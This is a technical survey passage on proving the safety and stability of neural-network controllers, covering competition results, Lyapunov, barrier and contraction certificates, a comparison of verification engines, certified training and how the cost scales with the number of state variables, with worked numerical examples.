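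ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify continuous systems, has a category for neural controllers. Four tools took part in 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology. NNV, which had become up to about ten times faster on one of the problems according to the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024), did not. Sasaki and colleagues report these results:

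| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved by all four tools |
| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA), three controllers | 4 | 5 or 20 s | All proved |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | Proved |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | Proved for slow descents, refuted for fast ones |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Proved by three tools, refuted by immrax |
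| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | One proved, one refuted |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Refuted |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | Proved |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | Proved by two tools |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Undecided |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, two controllers | 4 | 6 s | Both proved |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | Proved only for a smaller set of starts |

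The tools give different answers for the single pendulum, even with the same controller, because immrax models the controller as reacting continuously, while the others model it as updating its output every 0.05 seconds.

The largest system with a proof is a quadrotor that has to climb to about one metre and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach had to split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when six of the twelve variables started within 0.004 of zero instead of 0.4, which makes the volume of the set a trillion times smaller. The other six variables start at exactly zero in every version, so the proofs do not cover a drone that starts tilted or turning.

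The airplane also has 12 variables, but refuting its specification required only one run that violated it. The tools still compute rigorous bounds on such a run, because an ordinary simulation has rounding and approximation errors.

The VerticalCAS refutations are less alarming than they look. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending at 19.5 to 28.5 feet per second, and the two are 25 seconds away from meeting horizontally. The specification requires them to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds, so a violation leaves at least 15 seconds to avoid a collision. No controller could meet this requirement at the fastest descent, because a gap of 133 feet shrinks to about 97 feet in two seconds even if the aircraft accelerates upwards as strongly as the benchmark allows. These failures therefore don't contradict the 2019 work on VerticalCAS,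 which reported a proof of safety.

The spacecraft problem remained unsolved, although the motion is simple and simulations show no violation. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to this nonlinear specification, but it can't be the only reason, since CORA's enclosure also grew out of control over the 40 seconds. The specification also leaves almost no room for error, since at the closest starting distance the spacecraft can start at up to 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach proved the specification in about seven seconds after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

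The cart-pole is probably hard to verify because its controller acts so often. It updates every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, compared with 50 times for the quadrotor, and each update can add to the error. CORA proved the specification only after its developers reduced the range of every starting variable to 40% of its original width, which left less than 3% of the original volume.

How a controller is trained can matter as much as which tool verifies it. The obstacle-avoidance problem has two controllers, one trained in the ordinary way on single points and the other on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets. JuliaReach could verify only the controller trained on sets.

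The organisers used the same 12 problems and the same hardware in 2025, and the tools settled almost the same cases. The main improvement was that JuliaReach ran faster, taking 14 minutes on the double pendulum instead of 40. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than many networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation.

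## How is a neural controller proved stable or safe for all time?

Reachable sets cover a limited period, and their error tends to grow with every step. To prove something about all future time, control engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which is a function of the state that falls along every trajectory in a region. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the idea in 1892 in his work on the stability of motion. Energy is the classic example. A marble rolling in a bowl speeds up and slows down, but friction keeps reducing its total energy, so we can tell without calculating its path that it will come to rest at the bottom.

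For a neural controller, the verifier only has to prove an inequality about a single step, so errors don't build up over time. However, the inequality must hold throughout a region, not just along the paths from a small set of starting states, and someone must first find a suitable function, usually by training one alongside the controller.

### The conditions

Let g be the closed loop, so that g(x) is the next state after x, and let x* be the rest point, where g(x*) = x*. A function V is a Lyapunov function on a set S if

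V(x*) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other x in S,

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S,

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V loses at least 10% of its value at every step, and after 44 steps less than 1% is left. Since V is zero only at the rest point, the state must approach it.

This reasoning fails if a trajectory leaves S, because the conditions apply only to states in S. S therefore has to be forward invariant, meaning that no trajectory that starts in S ever leaves it. The natural candidates are the sublevel sets of V, which contain every state with V(x) < ρ for some threshold ρ, because a trajectory that starts below ρ can't reach it if V only decreases.

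The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to x*. A set S that meets the conditions always lies inside this region but may be much smaller. As the *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) points out, how much of the region a proof covers depends on the choice of V.

A verifier doesn't need to check the first two conditions if V has the right form. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use

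V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where φ is an ordinary neural network, R is a matrix of trained numbers, I is the identity matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The first term is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere except at x*. They also shift the controller's output so that at x* it gives exactly the input that holds the plant there.

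*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) introduced an early method for training a controller and a Lyapunov function together, and reported much larger regions of attraction than standard linear designs. But Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that this method and a later one did not ensure that the controller gives the correct output at the target state. The target may then not be a rest point, so the guarantee of convergence is unsound.

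### From a sublevel set to a box

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work on boxes, but a sublevel set has a curved boundary that depends on V. Earlier methods therefore proved that V decreases everywhere in a box B, then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside B.

Yang and colleagues replaced these steps with one condition. For every x in B, either

V(x) ≥ ρ,

or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in B.

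The certified set S contains every x in B with V(x) < ρ. If x is in S, the first alternative is false, so the second must hold. The next state is then in B and its value of V is below ρ, so it is also in S. Repeating this argument shows that every later state is in S.

The condition that g(x) lies in B is needed because a discrete-time plant can jump over the edge of the box in one step. V might be low where the plant lands, but the verifier has proved nothing about states outside B.

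### A worked example

Consider a plant with one state variable,

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t),

which drifts 20% further from zero at every step if nothing controls it. The controller is u = −0.7 × clip(x), where clip(x) limits x to the range from −1 to 1, like a motor that cannot push harder than 0.7. This is a very small ReLU network, because clip(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

When x is between −1 and 1, the next state is 0.5x. When x is above 1, it is 1.2x − 0.7, and negative states behave symmetrically. At x = 3.5 the motor balances the drift, since 1.2 × 3.5 − 0.7 = 3.5. States closer to zero converge to zero and states further away diverge, so the true region of attraction is |x| < 3.5.

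With V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.1, the condition up to x = 1 is 0.5x ≤ 0.9x, which is true. Above 1, it is 1.2x − 0.7 ≤ 0.9x, which is true up to x = 7/3. The certified set is therefore |x| < 7/3, two-thirds of the true region. A state such as 3 also converges, but it is excluded because its first step, to 2.9, reduces V by only 3%, less than the required 10%. Setting κ = 0.01 would extend the certified set to |x| < 10/3 but guarantee a much slower rate of convergence.

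If B is the box from −4 to 4, V does not fall everywhere in it. For instance, the state moves from 3.8 to 3.86, and from 4 it leaves the box. No other V would work either, because a state at 3.5 never moves, so no function of it can fall. The two-step method therefore fails on this box, but the combined condition succeeds because all these states have V(x) ≥ ρ and the verifier can ignore them.

With ρ = 2.3, three pieces cover the positive half of the box:

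| Piece | Why the condition holds |
|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4 | V(x) is at least 2.3 |
| 1 to 2.3 | 0.9x − (1.2x − 0.7) = 0.7 − 0.3x, which is at least 0.01, and the next state is between 0.5 and 2.06 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.9x − 0.5x = 0.4x, which is never negative, and the next state is between 0 and 0.5 |

Yang and colleagues use bisection to find the largest ρ that works, with a complete verification run for each trial value. Here, 2 would succeed, 3 and 2.5 would fail, 2.25 would succeed, and the trial values would converge to 7/3.

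### Why V rarely falls on the whole box

In this example, the two-step method would have worked on a smaller box, from −2.3 to 2.3. With more variables, shrinking the box works poorly because a box fits a curved region badly. Yang and colleagues give an example in which every step moves a point in the plane 10% closer to the origin. B is the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, and V is the squared distance from the origin. No trajectory leaves the square, so the combined condition certifies all of it. The two-step method certifies only the largest circle inside the square, which has 79% of the area. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball fills 8% of the cube.

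If a box is large enough to hold the whole region of attraction, most of the box may lie outside the region. For a cart-pole with four state variables, Li and colleagues' two-stage method produced a region that filled less than 1% of its training box. When Yang and colleagues trained a controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane (six state variables) and required V to fall on the whole box, projected gradient descent always found counterexamples. With the combined condition, they obtained a controller that α,β-CROWN verified in 1.1 hours.

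A proof that V falls can also cover less than a full sublevel set. Ladner and colleagues explain that in the 2026 verification competition, each specification about the simulated drone covered a randomly chosen ring, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The 68 specifications that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved therefore certify a region of attraction only if the rings together cover one.

### Close to the rest point

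At the rest point, both sides of the inequality are zero, so there is no margin for loose bounds. Suppose a verifier uses intervals on the piece from 0 to h in the example. It bounds V(g(x)) between 0 and 0.5h, and 0.9V(x) between 0 and 0.9h. From these intervals alone, 0.9V(x) − V(g(x)) could be as low as −0.5h. Making h smaller brings this bound closer to zero, but it always stays negative.

Linear bounds avoid the problem here because they keep x in the formula and give 0.4x. This works only if the piece starts exactly at 0, since |x| has a kink there. Yang and colleagues therefore changed the splitting rule in α,β-CROWN to favour cuts at the rest point.

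SMT solvers have the same difficulty. dReal, the solver control researchers use most, searches for violations with a small tolerance δ. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) notes that the rest point always counts as a possible violation, however small δ is. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports severe computational bottlenecks around that point.

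The usual remedy is to handle a small neighbourhood of the rest point separately. Very close to x*, a smooth closed loop is almost linear, and for a stable linear system the Lyapunov equation gives a quadratic Lyapunov function. Researchers then prove by hand that the remaining nonlinearity is too small to invalidate this function inside the neighbourhood. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses a mathematical bound for the inner part and dReal or α,β-CROWN for the shell around it. In the example, the closed loop is exactly linear for |x| ≤ 1, so the solver would only have to check the states from 1 to 2.3. A ReLU controller with a kink at the rest point would need a different argument.

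### Continuous time

Most machines move continuously rather than in steps. If f(x, π(x)) is the velocity of the state, V changes at the rate ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)), where the gradient ∇V lists the slope of V in each variable. The condition becomes

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x).

In continuous time, the verifier has to bound the gradient of a neural network as well as the network itself. α,β-CROWN adds the operations that calculate the gradient to the computation graph and bounds them like any others. The continuous-time condition multiplies the gradient by the velocity, and both vary across the box, so the linear bounds on their product are loose. The discrete-time condition has no such product. Li and colleagues say these multiplications are the main reason their continuous-time proofs are hard to extend to more variables.

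Their theorem uses two thresholds, c₁ < c₂, and two conditions:

- V falls at the required rate wherever c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂.
- On the faces of the box, the velocity does not point outwards wherever V(x) ≤ c₂.

If both hold, every trajectory that starts with V(x) ≤ c₂ reaches the smaller set V(x) ≤ c₁ and stays there. With the rate above, reaching it takes at most ln(c₂/c₁)/κ units of time. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the state converges to x*, only that it ends up near x* if c₁ is small. Li and colleagues need to leave out the smaller set because their V is not exactly zero at the rest point. Some earlier work left out a small box instead, but a sublevel set is better because trajectories can't leave it once they enter.

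The second condition replaces the requirement that the next state lies in B. For a pendulum, it restricts the certified region considerably. On the face where the angle is at its upper limit, the angle must not be increasing. No controller can ensure this for a pendulum that is already swinging outwards, because a motor can change the angle only by first changing the speed. The certified region therefore has to avoid the half of the face where the pendulum is swinging outwards.

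Li and colleagues also find the thresholds without repeated runs. When the tool finds a counterexample during branch and bound, it moves c₁ or c₂ to exclude that point and continues. The pieces it has already proved stay proved, because narrowing the band means the condition has to hold at fewer states.

If c₁ and c₂ are almost equal, the theorem shows only that trajectories never leave the set. Li and colleagues proved this weaker property for the six-variable drone, with c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.20001. Even this proof took α,β-CROWN 58 hours, and it does not show whether the drone ever settles.

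### Barrier functions and limited actuators

Sometimes it is enough to prove that a machine never leaves a safe set. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In continuous time, the condition for a fixed controller is

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some positive number α. Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. The closer the state comes to the edge, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all. The box has to contain the whole safe set.

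The limits of the actuators (motors, brakes and so on) determine which safe sets are possible. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at speed v, is at distance d, and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. The function h = d is useless, because a car one metre from the wall at 20 metres per second has a positive h and will still crash. A better choice is

h = d − v²/10,

which is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so h is 10 when the wall is 50 metres away. Under full braking, d and v²/10 shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant and the condition holds. If worn brakes managed only 4 metres per second squared, h would fall even under full braking, and the proof would fail at the edge.

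This h is a control barrier function, which requires only that at each safe state, some permitted input meets the condition. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the control input enters the equations of motion linearly, so the rate of change of h is also linear in the input. That rate therefore reaches its maximum at a corner of the permitted range, such as full braking or full acceleration. For a drone with four independently limited rotors, the range has 16 corners. For every x in the box, the verifier proves that either h(x) is negative or at least one corner meets the condition.

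Such a proof shows that a safe input always exists, but not that the neural controller chooses one. Proving that requires including the controller in the computation graph, as in the first formula. Because a car that never moves is also safe, neither proof shows that the machine completes its task.

### Contraction metrics

A contraction metric proves that any two trajectories approach each other. Unlike a Lyapunov function, it doesn't refer to a particular rest point. The closed loop is contracting if

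d(g(x), g(y)) ≤ r × d(x, y) for all x and y in an invariant set,

where r is a number below 1 and d measures distance, though not necessarily in the ordinary way.

Whether the one-variable example is contracting depends on how distance is measured. States 2 and 2.1 move to 1.7 and 1.82, so the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.12, although both eventually converge to zero. The system is therefore not contracting on |x| < 7/3 under ordinary distance. If the length of a tiny step at x is instead multiplied by 1/(3.5 − |x|)², which gives more weight to steps far from zero, the gap shrinks from 0.048 to 0.040. Under this measure, gaps shrink by a factor of at least 1.2 everywhere in the set.

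With several variables, a matrix M(x) sets these weights, and the squared length of a small step s at x is sᵀM(x)s. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, showed that checking nearby pairs of states is enough. Any two distant states can be joined by a path inside the set, and if every short piece of the path shrinks, so does the whole path. Older conditions required the closed loop to be differentiable, which it generally isn't with a ReLU controller, and their matrix inequalities produced up to 2ⁿ − 1 checks for n variables. The new condition is a single inequality, but the verifier has to consider the state and the step together, which doubles the number of inputs.

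They first used a Lyapunov function to find an invariant set, then certified contraction on as much of it as they could. All four systems have two state variables:

| System | Share certified, neural metric | Share certified, constant metric | Time with neural metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 33.7% | 109 s |
| Polynomial system | 92.8% | 13.8% | 290 s |
| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31.3% | 62 s |
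| Pendulum with a neural controller | 88.6% | None | 5.8 hours |

Only the pendulum has a neural controller, and its proof took more than 70 times as long as any of the others.

### Comparing the proof engines

Sum-of-squares programming proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. In the one-variable example with V = x² and |x| ≤ 1, the margin is 0.9x² − 0.25x² = 0.65x², which is a square. The proof covers the rest point, so it doesn't need to exclude a neighbourhood around it, and the method can also work on sublevel sets without a box. However, the plant, the controller and V must all be polynomials or be described by polynomial constraints, which is impractical for most neural networks.

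Mixed-integer solvers handle ReLU networks exactly, but they require a piecewise-linear approximation of any plant whose equations contain sines or products of variables. The solver dReal accepts sines, exponentials and smooth activation functions directly, but it has mostly worked for small networks and plants with two state variables.

Two of the studies above compared α,β-CROWN with these solvers. The dReal rows in the table cover continuous-time problems from Li and colleagues' two-stage paper, and the mixed-integer rows cover discrete-time problems from Yang and colleagues.

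| System | State variables | Other engine | Its time | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | dReal | 10.9 hours | 3.9 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | dReal | 25 minutes | 3.6 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | dReal | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | dReal | No result | 21 hours |
| Pendulum | 2 | Mixed-integer | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | Mixed-integer | 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
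| Cart-pole | 4 | Mixed-integer | 448 s | 129 s |
| Aircraft in a vertical plane | 6 | Mixed-integer | 1,935 s | 217 s |

The advantage over dReal is very large, while the advantage over mixed-integer solvers appears only in the larger systems. For the last row, the rival code was supposed to check every state whose largest variable was between 0.1 and 1 in absolute value, but it mistakenly used the smallest variable. With six variables, this left only about 53% of the intended region. Yang and colleagues used the same reduced region to keep the comparison fair. After the rival developers fixed the error, their method could no longer train a controller for this aircraft.

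Neither comparison is independent, because α,β-CROWN's developers, who also wrote the tutorial, took part in both studies.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes bound propagation, arguing that existing linear relaxations focus on robustness to changed inputs rather than on Lyapunov conditions. It instead proposes branch and bound with Taylor expansions, which use the slope and curvature of a smooth network to obtain tighter bounds on each piece of the input region.

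For ReLU networks, *Hyperlyve* (Paré, 2026) takes the opposite approach and works with the regions where V is linear. No neuron switches on or off within such a region, so the gradient of V is constant, and the product that makes continuous-time proofs difficult becomes a fixed combination of the plant's velocities. Paré's version handles networks with one hidden layer. A second paper, also called *Hyperlyve* (2026), extends the method to deeper networks and reports that it checked valid Lyapunov functions in seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck reached a one-hour limit. This is also a developer's own test. The number of regions can grow very quickly as networks gain neurons and inputs.

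## How are controllers trained to be provable, and how large a system can be handled?

Theory guarantees that a suitable Lyapunov function V exists for practically every closed loop that converges to its rest point, but V may be too complicated to find or verify. Researchers therefore usually train V and the controller together, so that each can adapt to the other. Most of the resulting proofs are for systems with two to six state variables, because computation grows very quickly with each additional variable.

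### Why good performance is not enough

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a controller using the reward from its trajectories, and some flaws hardly affect that reward. In the one-variable example from the previous section, the closed loop halves the state at every step near zero. If the controller always added 0.001 to its output, the state would settle at 0.002 instead of 0. Most rewards would barely change, but zero would no longer be a rest point, so no Lyapunov function could exist for it.

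Developers can rule out this flaw by building the correct output into the controller's formula. Finding V remains difficult even when the controller works, as Li and colleagues found with their two-stage method. The first stage trains a controller and a rough V from short simulations. They tested both on a cart-pole, which has four state variables, and on a drone that moves in a vertical plane, which has six. In every training run, all the trajectories they sampled from the candidate region converged, but projected gradient descent also found states where V did not fall. These versions of V therefore could not prove that the controllers were stable, although they may well have been.

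### Training on counterexamples

Counterexample-guided training, which Ouroboros used for database indexes, can also adjust a controller and V together. The counterexamples are states in the candidate region where V doesn't fall fast enough or the next state leaves the box. The loss also needs a term that favours a large region. Otherwise, training could raise V almost everywhere, leaving hardly any states below the threshold ρ to verify.

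The early method *Neural Lyapunov Control* used an SMT solver to find counterexamples and check the final result. According to Yang and colleagues, it had trouble with more than two state variables. Its pendulum test was also easy, because the motor could exert more than eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. *Lyapunov-stable Neural-Network Control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) instead used a mixed-integer solver, which could handle more variables.

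Yang and colleagues did not call a solver during training. They found counterexamples by projected gradient descent, which takes far less computation, and ran the verifier only afterwards. To enlarge the region, they chose candidate states for it to contain and penalised the networks whenever V exceeded ρ at any of these states. They took the first candidates from a level curve of the V from a classical linear design, because irregularly placed candidates could pull the region in conflicting directions. They also penalised large weights, which make a network harder to bound, and started with a small box and gradually enlarged it.

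This approach has two weaknesses. First, it needs a good starting point, usually a classical controller or one from reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues report that without one, training cannot easily eliminate the counterexamples, which accumulate until training fails. When they trained on counterexamples alone, no controller for the cart-pole or the drone passed even the test with sampled trajectories.

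The other weakness is that training stops as soon as the search finds no more counterexamples, even if the result is still hard to prove. Suppose the controller in the one-variable example is u = −k × clip(x), where training can choose any k up to the motor's limit of 0.7. The aim is to certify that V(x) = |x| falls by at least 10% per step for all states up to 2. For x between 1 and 2, the next state is 1.2x − k, which must not exceed 0.9x. The hardest state is 2, which needs a k of at least 0.6. If training starts at k = 0.4, it finds counterexamples between 1.33 and 2, raises k to 0.6, and stops because none are left.

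The specification is now true, but it has no margin at x = 2. On the piece from 2 − w to 2, a verifier that uses intervals compares the largest possible next state, 1.8, with the lowest upper limit, 0.9 × (2 − w). This limit is below 1.8 for every positive w, so the proof fails however finely the verifier splits the piece. Linear bounds would succeed here because the formula is simple. In a larger network they also have errors, and proving a specification with almost no margin can take an enormous number of pieces.

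### Training on boxes

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the verifier's bounds into the training loss. Certified training for image classifiers uses one small box around each picture, but a Lyapunov proof has to cover the whole region of interest, and bounds over a single box that large would be useless. The method therefore trains on smaller boxes that together cover the region, and splits the difficult ones as training proceeds.

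For each box, the verifier computes an upper limit on how badly any state in it could violate the specification. The loss is the sum of the positive limits plus a small penalty for violations that projected gradient descent finds. After each round of training, the program halves every box it could not prove, cutting along the variable that gives the lowest loss. If later changes to the weights make a proved box unprovable, the program splits it too.

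In the one-variable example, the piece from 1.75 to 2 requires 2.4 − k to be at most 0.9 × 1.75, or 1.575, so k must be at least 0.825, which is more than the motor allows. After two cuts, the outermost piece runs from 1.9375 to 2, and a k of about 0.66 is enough. Minimizing the loss now raises k from 0.6 to 0.66, and the interval proof succeeds, which neither splitting nor training could have achieved alone.

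For the planar drone, Shi and colleagues started with 46,336 boxes and ended with about 29 million, 95.6% of which needed no further splitting. They passed all the boxes to α,β-CROWN, which split the remaining 4.4% and completed the proof. Reusing the training boxes doesn't weaken the proof, because the verifier bounds each box again and the boxes leave no gaps.

The table compares their results with those of Yang and colleagues. The size of each certified region is its volume in the units of the state variables, so sizes are comparable only within a row. The drone in the last row has to estimate its state from sensor readings, which adds four estimation errors to its four state variables.

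| Plant (variables) | Method | Certified region | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor (2) | Yang | 239 | 8.4 min | 33 s |
| | Shi | 505 | 1.7 min | 1.8 s |
| Vehicle following a path (2) | Yang | 18.3 | 12.4 min | 39 s |
| | Shi | 20.8 | 3.3 min | 3.0 s |
| Cart-pole (4) | Shi | 1.35 | 48.7 min | 2.7 s |
| Aircraft in a vertical plane (6) | Shi | 47.0 | 1 h | 16 s |
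| Planar drone (6) | Yang | 3.29 | 8.1 min | 1.1 h |
| | Shi | 54.4 | 1.5 h | 49 s |
| Planar drone with sensors (8) | Yang | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.5 min | 8.9 h |
| | Shi | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 h | 0.8 h |

Li and colleagues say in their tutorial that certified training makes the planar drone five times faster to verify. Shi and colleagues found a much larger difference in their experiments. Verification took 49 seconds rather than 1.1 hours, about 80 times faster. Without the training boxes it took 144 seconds, still about 27 times faster. The factor of five may come from an earlier version of the work.

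These factors exclude training time. With training included, the total for the planar drone rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours, because certified training does much of the verification in advance. For the drone with sensors, the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8. The training boxes were essential for this drone, since without them α,β-CROWN had not finished after 12 hours.

The growth in volume is also less impressive than it looks, because a region with 16 times the volume in six variables is only about 1.6 times as wide in each. The two papers also list different boxes for the planar drone: Yang and colleagues allow tilts of up to 90°, and Shi and colleagues up to 180°. Even the larger certified region fills only about 1% of its box.

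### Learning where the region ends

Both methods require the developer to choose a box in advance, and the certified region can't extend beyond it. Li and colleagues let the box grow during training. They also train V to approximate a function whose shape reveals the true region of attraction, an idea that comes from a theorem by the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov.

Let T(x) be the sum of all distances from the rest point along the trajectory that starts at x. In the one-variable example with k = 0.7, T(1) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. T(2) and T(3) are about 6.9 and 22.9, and T grows without limit as x approaches 3.5, the edge of the region of attraction. The function tanh(T/10) maps these three values to 0.20, 0.60 and 0.98 and approaches 1 at the edge, so it is below 1 exactly when |x| < 3.5. The simpler choice V(x) = |x| certified only |x| < 7/3.

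Calculating T directly would require simulating each trajectory until it converged. But T(2) is 2 plus T(1.7), since 1.7 is the next state. The program can therefore simulate a short stretch and use the network's estimate for the rest. Li and colleagues work in continuous time, where an integral replaces the sum, and found that simulating even 0.01 seconds helped.

Li and colleagues also choose the training states carefully. States outside the current region tend to make it shrink, while states inside it don't show where it could grow. With many variables, the region fills so little of the box that almost all random samples fall outside it. They therefore use gradient descent to find one batch of states inside the region and another where V is close to 1. From time to time, they simulate trajectories from the current region and enlarge the box to include the farthest points of those that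 converge. Once the controller and V almost work, a second stage removes the remaining counterexamples.

Both the sampling and the second stage were necessary. With random sampling instead, no controller for the cart-pole or the planar drone passed any test. With the full method, α,β-CROWN verified the cart-pole controller in every run, and projected gradient descent found no counterexamples for the drone controller.

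The certified region for the cart-pole had an average volume of 306, compared with 0.93 for an earlier version of Shi and colleagues' method, which succeeded in only one run out of five. This is about 330 times the volume, or four times the width in each variable. Part of the gain comes from the choice of box, because Shi and colleagues' box for the cart-pole runs from −1 to 1 in every variable and has a volume of 16, too small to contain a region of 306. The larger region took 21 hours to verify, compared with 2.7 seconds for the smaller one in the table, although some of that difference comes from the harder continuous-time condition.

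For plants with six variables, Li and colleagues mostly had to rely on searching for counterexamples. They also trained a controller for a drone in three dimensions, which has 12 state variables. More than a million sampled trajectories converged, but longer searches often found states where V did not fall. In those cases V was not a valid certificate, so even a faster verifier could not have proved it valid.

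### What each additional variable costs

Suppose a verifier has to cut every variable's range into 20 slices before its bounds are tight enough.

| State variables | Boxes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 400 |
| 4 | 160,000 |
| 6 | 64 million |
| 8 | 26 billion |
| 12 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

For the planar drone, α,β-CROWN went through about 154 million boxes in 49 seconds, or roughly 3 million per second. At that speed, 4 × 10¹⁵ boxes would take about 40 years. Certified training would also have to store the boxes, which would take about 400 petabytes at 24 four-byte limits per box.

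Splitting only where necessary can greatly reduce these numbers. Suppose the bounds are good enough everywhere except in one small corner, where each of six variables must be cut to one-sixteenth of its range. A uniform grid that fine has almost 17 million boxes. An adaptive verifier can isolate the corner by halving each variable's range four times, and these 24 cuts leave only 25 boxes.

In real problems, the proof is difficult in far more places than this. The drone's training set has 29 million boxes, about as many as a uniform grid with 17 or 18 slices per variable. Adaptive splitting makes the boxes much smaller where the proof is difficult, and a uniform grid of boxes that small would have needed many more. Even so, adaptive splitting still produced far more than the few dozen boxes of the ideal case.

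Much of the difficulty lies near the rest point. If V is quadratic and the closed loop is smooth, the margin in the specification shrinks with the square of the distance from the rest point. The error of the linear bounds shrinks with the square of the box's width. A box half as far from the rest point therefore has to be half as wide. The shell between distances 0.5 and 0.25 needs about as many boxes as the shell between 1 and 0.5, and the same holds for each further halving, so the total number of boxes grows without limit as the shells approach the rest point.

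One solution is to accept a small tolerance. In an example from Li and colleagues' tutorial, V has to fall by 10% at each step, but the verifier allows violations of this condition of up to 0.000001. The proof then shows that V eventually drops to about 0.00001, not that the system converges to the rest point, where V is zero. This is usually close enough in practice.

The boundary of the region causes similar trouble, because developers want the region to be as large as possible. With k = 0.7 in the one-variable example, the margin is 0.7 − 0.3x for states above 1, so the smallest margin there falls from 0.1 to 0.01 if the region ends at 2.3 instead of 2. With n variables, the boundary is a surface with n − 1 dimensions, so halving the width of the boxes along it multiplies their number by 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 2 for two variables, 32 for six and 2,048 for twelve.

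The pendulum shows how much the margin matters even when the number of variables stays the same. Shi and colleagues needed about 69,000 training boxes when the motor was strong and 2.3 million when it was barely strong enough to hold the pendulum horizontal.

The type of certificate also affects the cost. A contraction metric doubles the number of inputs, so a 12-variable drone would need 24.

### Dividing a machine into parts

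Verifying each part of a machine separately can avoid this growth. At 20 slices per variable, splitting twelve variables into two groups of six reduces the number of boxes from 4 × 10¹⁵ to 128 million. But the parts usually influence each other, so each proof has to assume something about how the other part behaves. An assume-guarantee proof also shows that each part behaves as the other part's proof assumes.

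Consider two parts with one variable each:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + 0.1x₂(t),

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + 0.1x₁(t).

If x₂ stays between −1 and 1, then x₁ does too, because its next value is at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 in size. The same holds with the roles reversed. If both variables are within their limits now, the two proofs show that both will be at the next step, and the same argument applies to every later step, so the reasoning isn't circular.

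A theorem in the tutorial by Li and colleagues supplies a more general condition for each part. They present it for outside disturbances such as wind, but the influence of a neighbouring part can play the same role. If w is the disturbance, the verifier proves that

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) measures how much the disturbance can raise V. If ψ(w) never exceeds κρ, the state can't leave the region where V is below or equal to ρ. In the example, V = |x₁|, κ = 0.5 and ψ(w) = 0.1|w|, which is at most 0.1. This is well below κρ = 0.5, so the guarantee holds with room to spare.

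Strong coupling can make this method fail even when the whole machine is stable. Suppose x₁ receives 0.6x₂ and x₂ receives −0.6x₁, with the factor 0.5 unchanged. The two variables spiral towards zero, and their distance from it shrinks by about 22% at each step. But if both have the same limit, the separate proof for x₁ fails, because the worst x₂ could push x₁ to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 times that limit. Choosing different limits doesn't help, because the proof for x₁ needs the limit on x₁ to be larger than the one on x₂, and the proof for x₂ needs the opposite.

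The signals each part receives from the others also count as inputs to its proof. If each group of six variables receives two signals from the other, each proof has eight inputs, and the two proofs together need about 51 billion boxes. At 3 million boxes per second, this would still be practical, taking about five hours. If each group depends on all six variables of the other, both proofs have 12 inputs, and dividing the system does not reduce the work.

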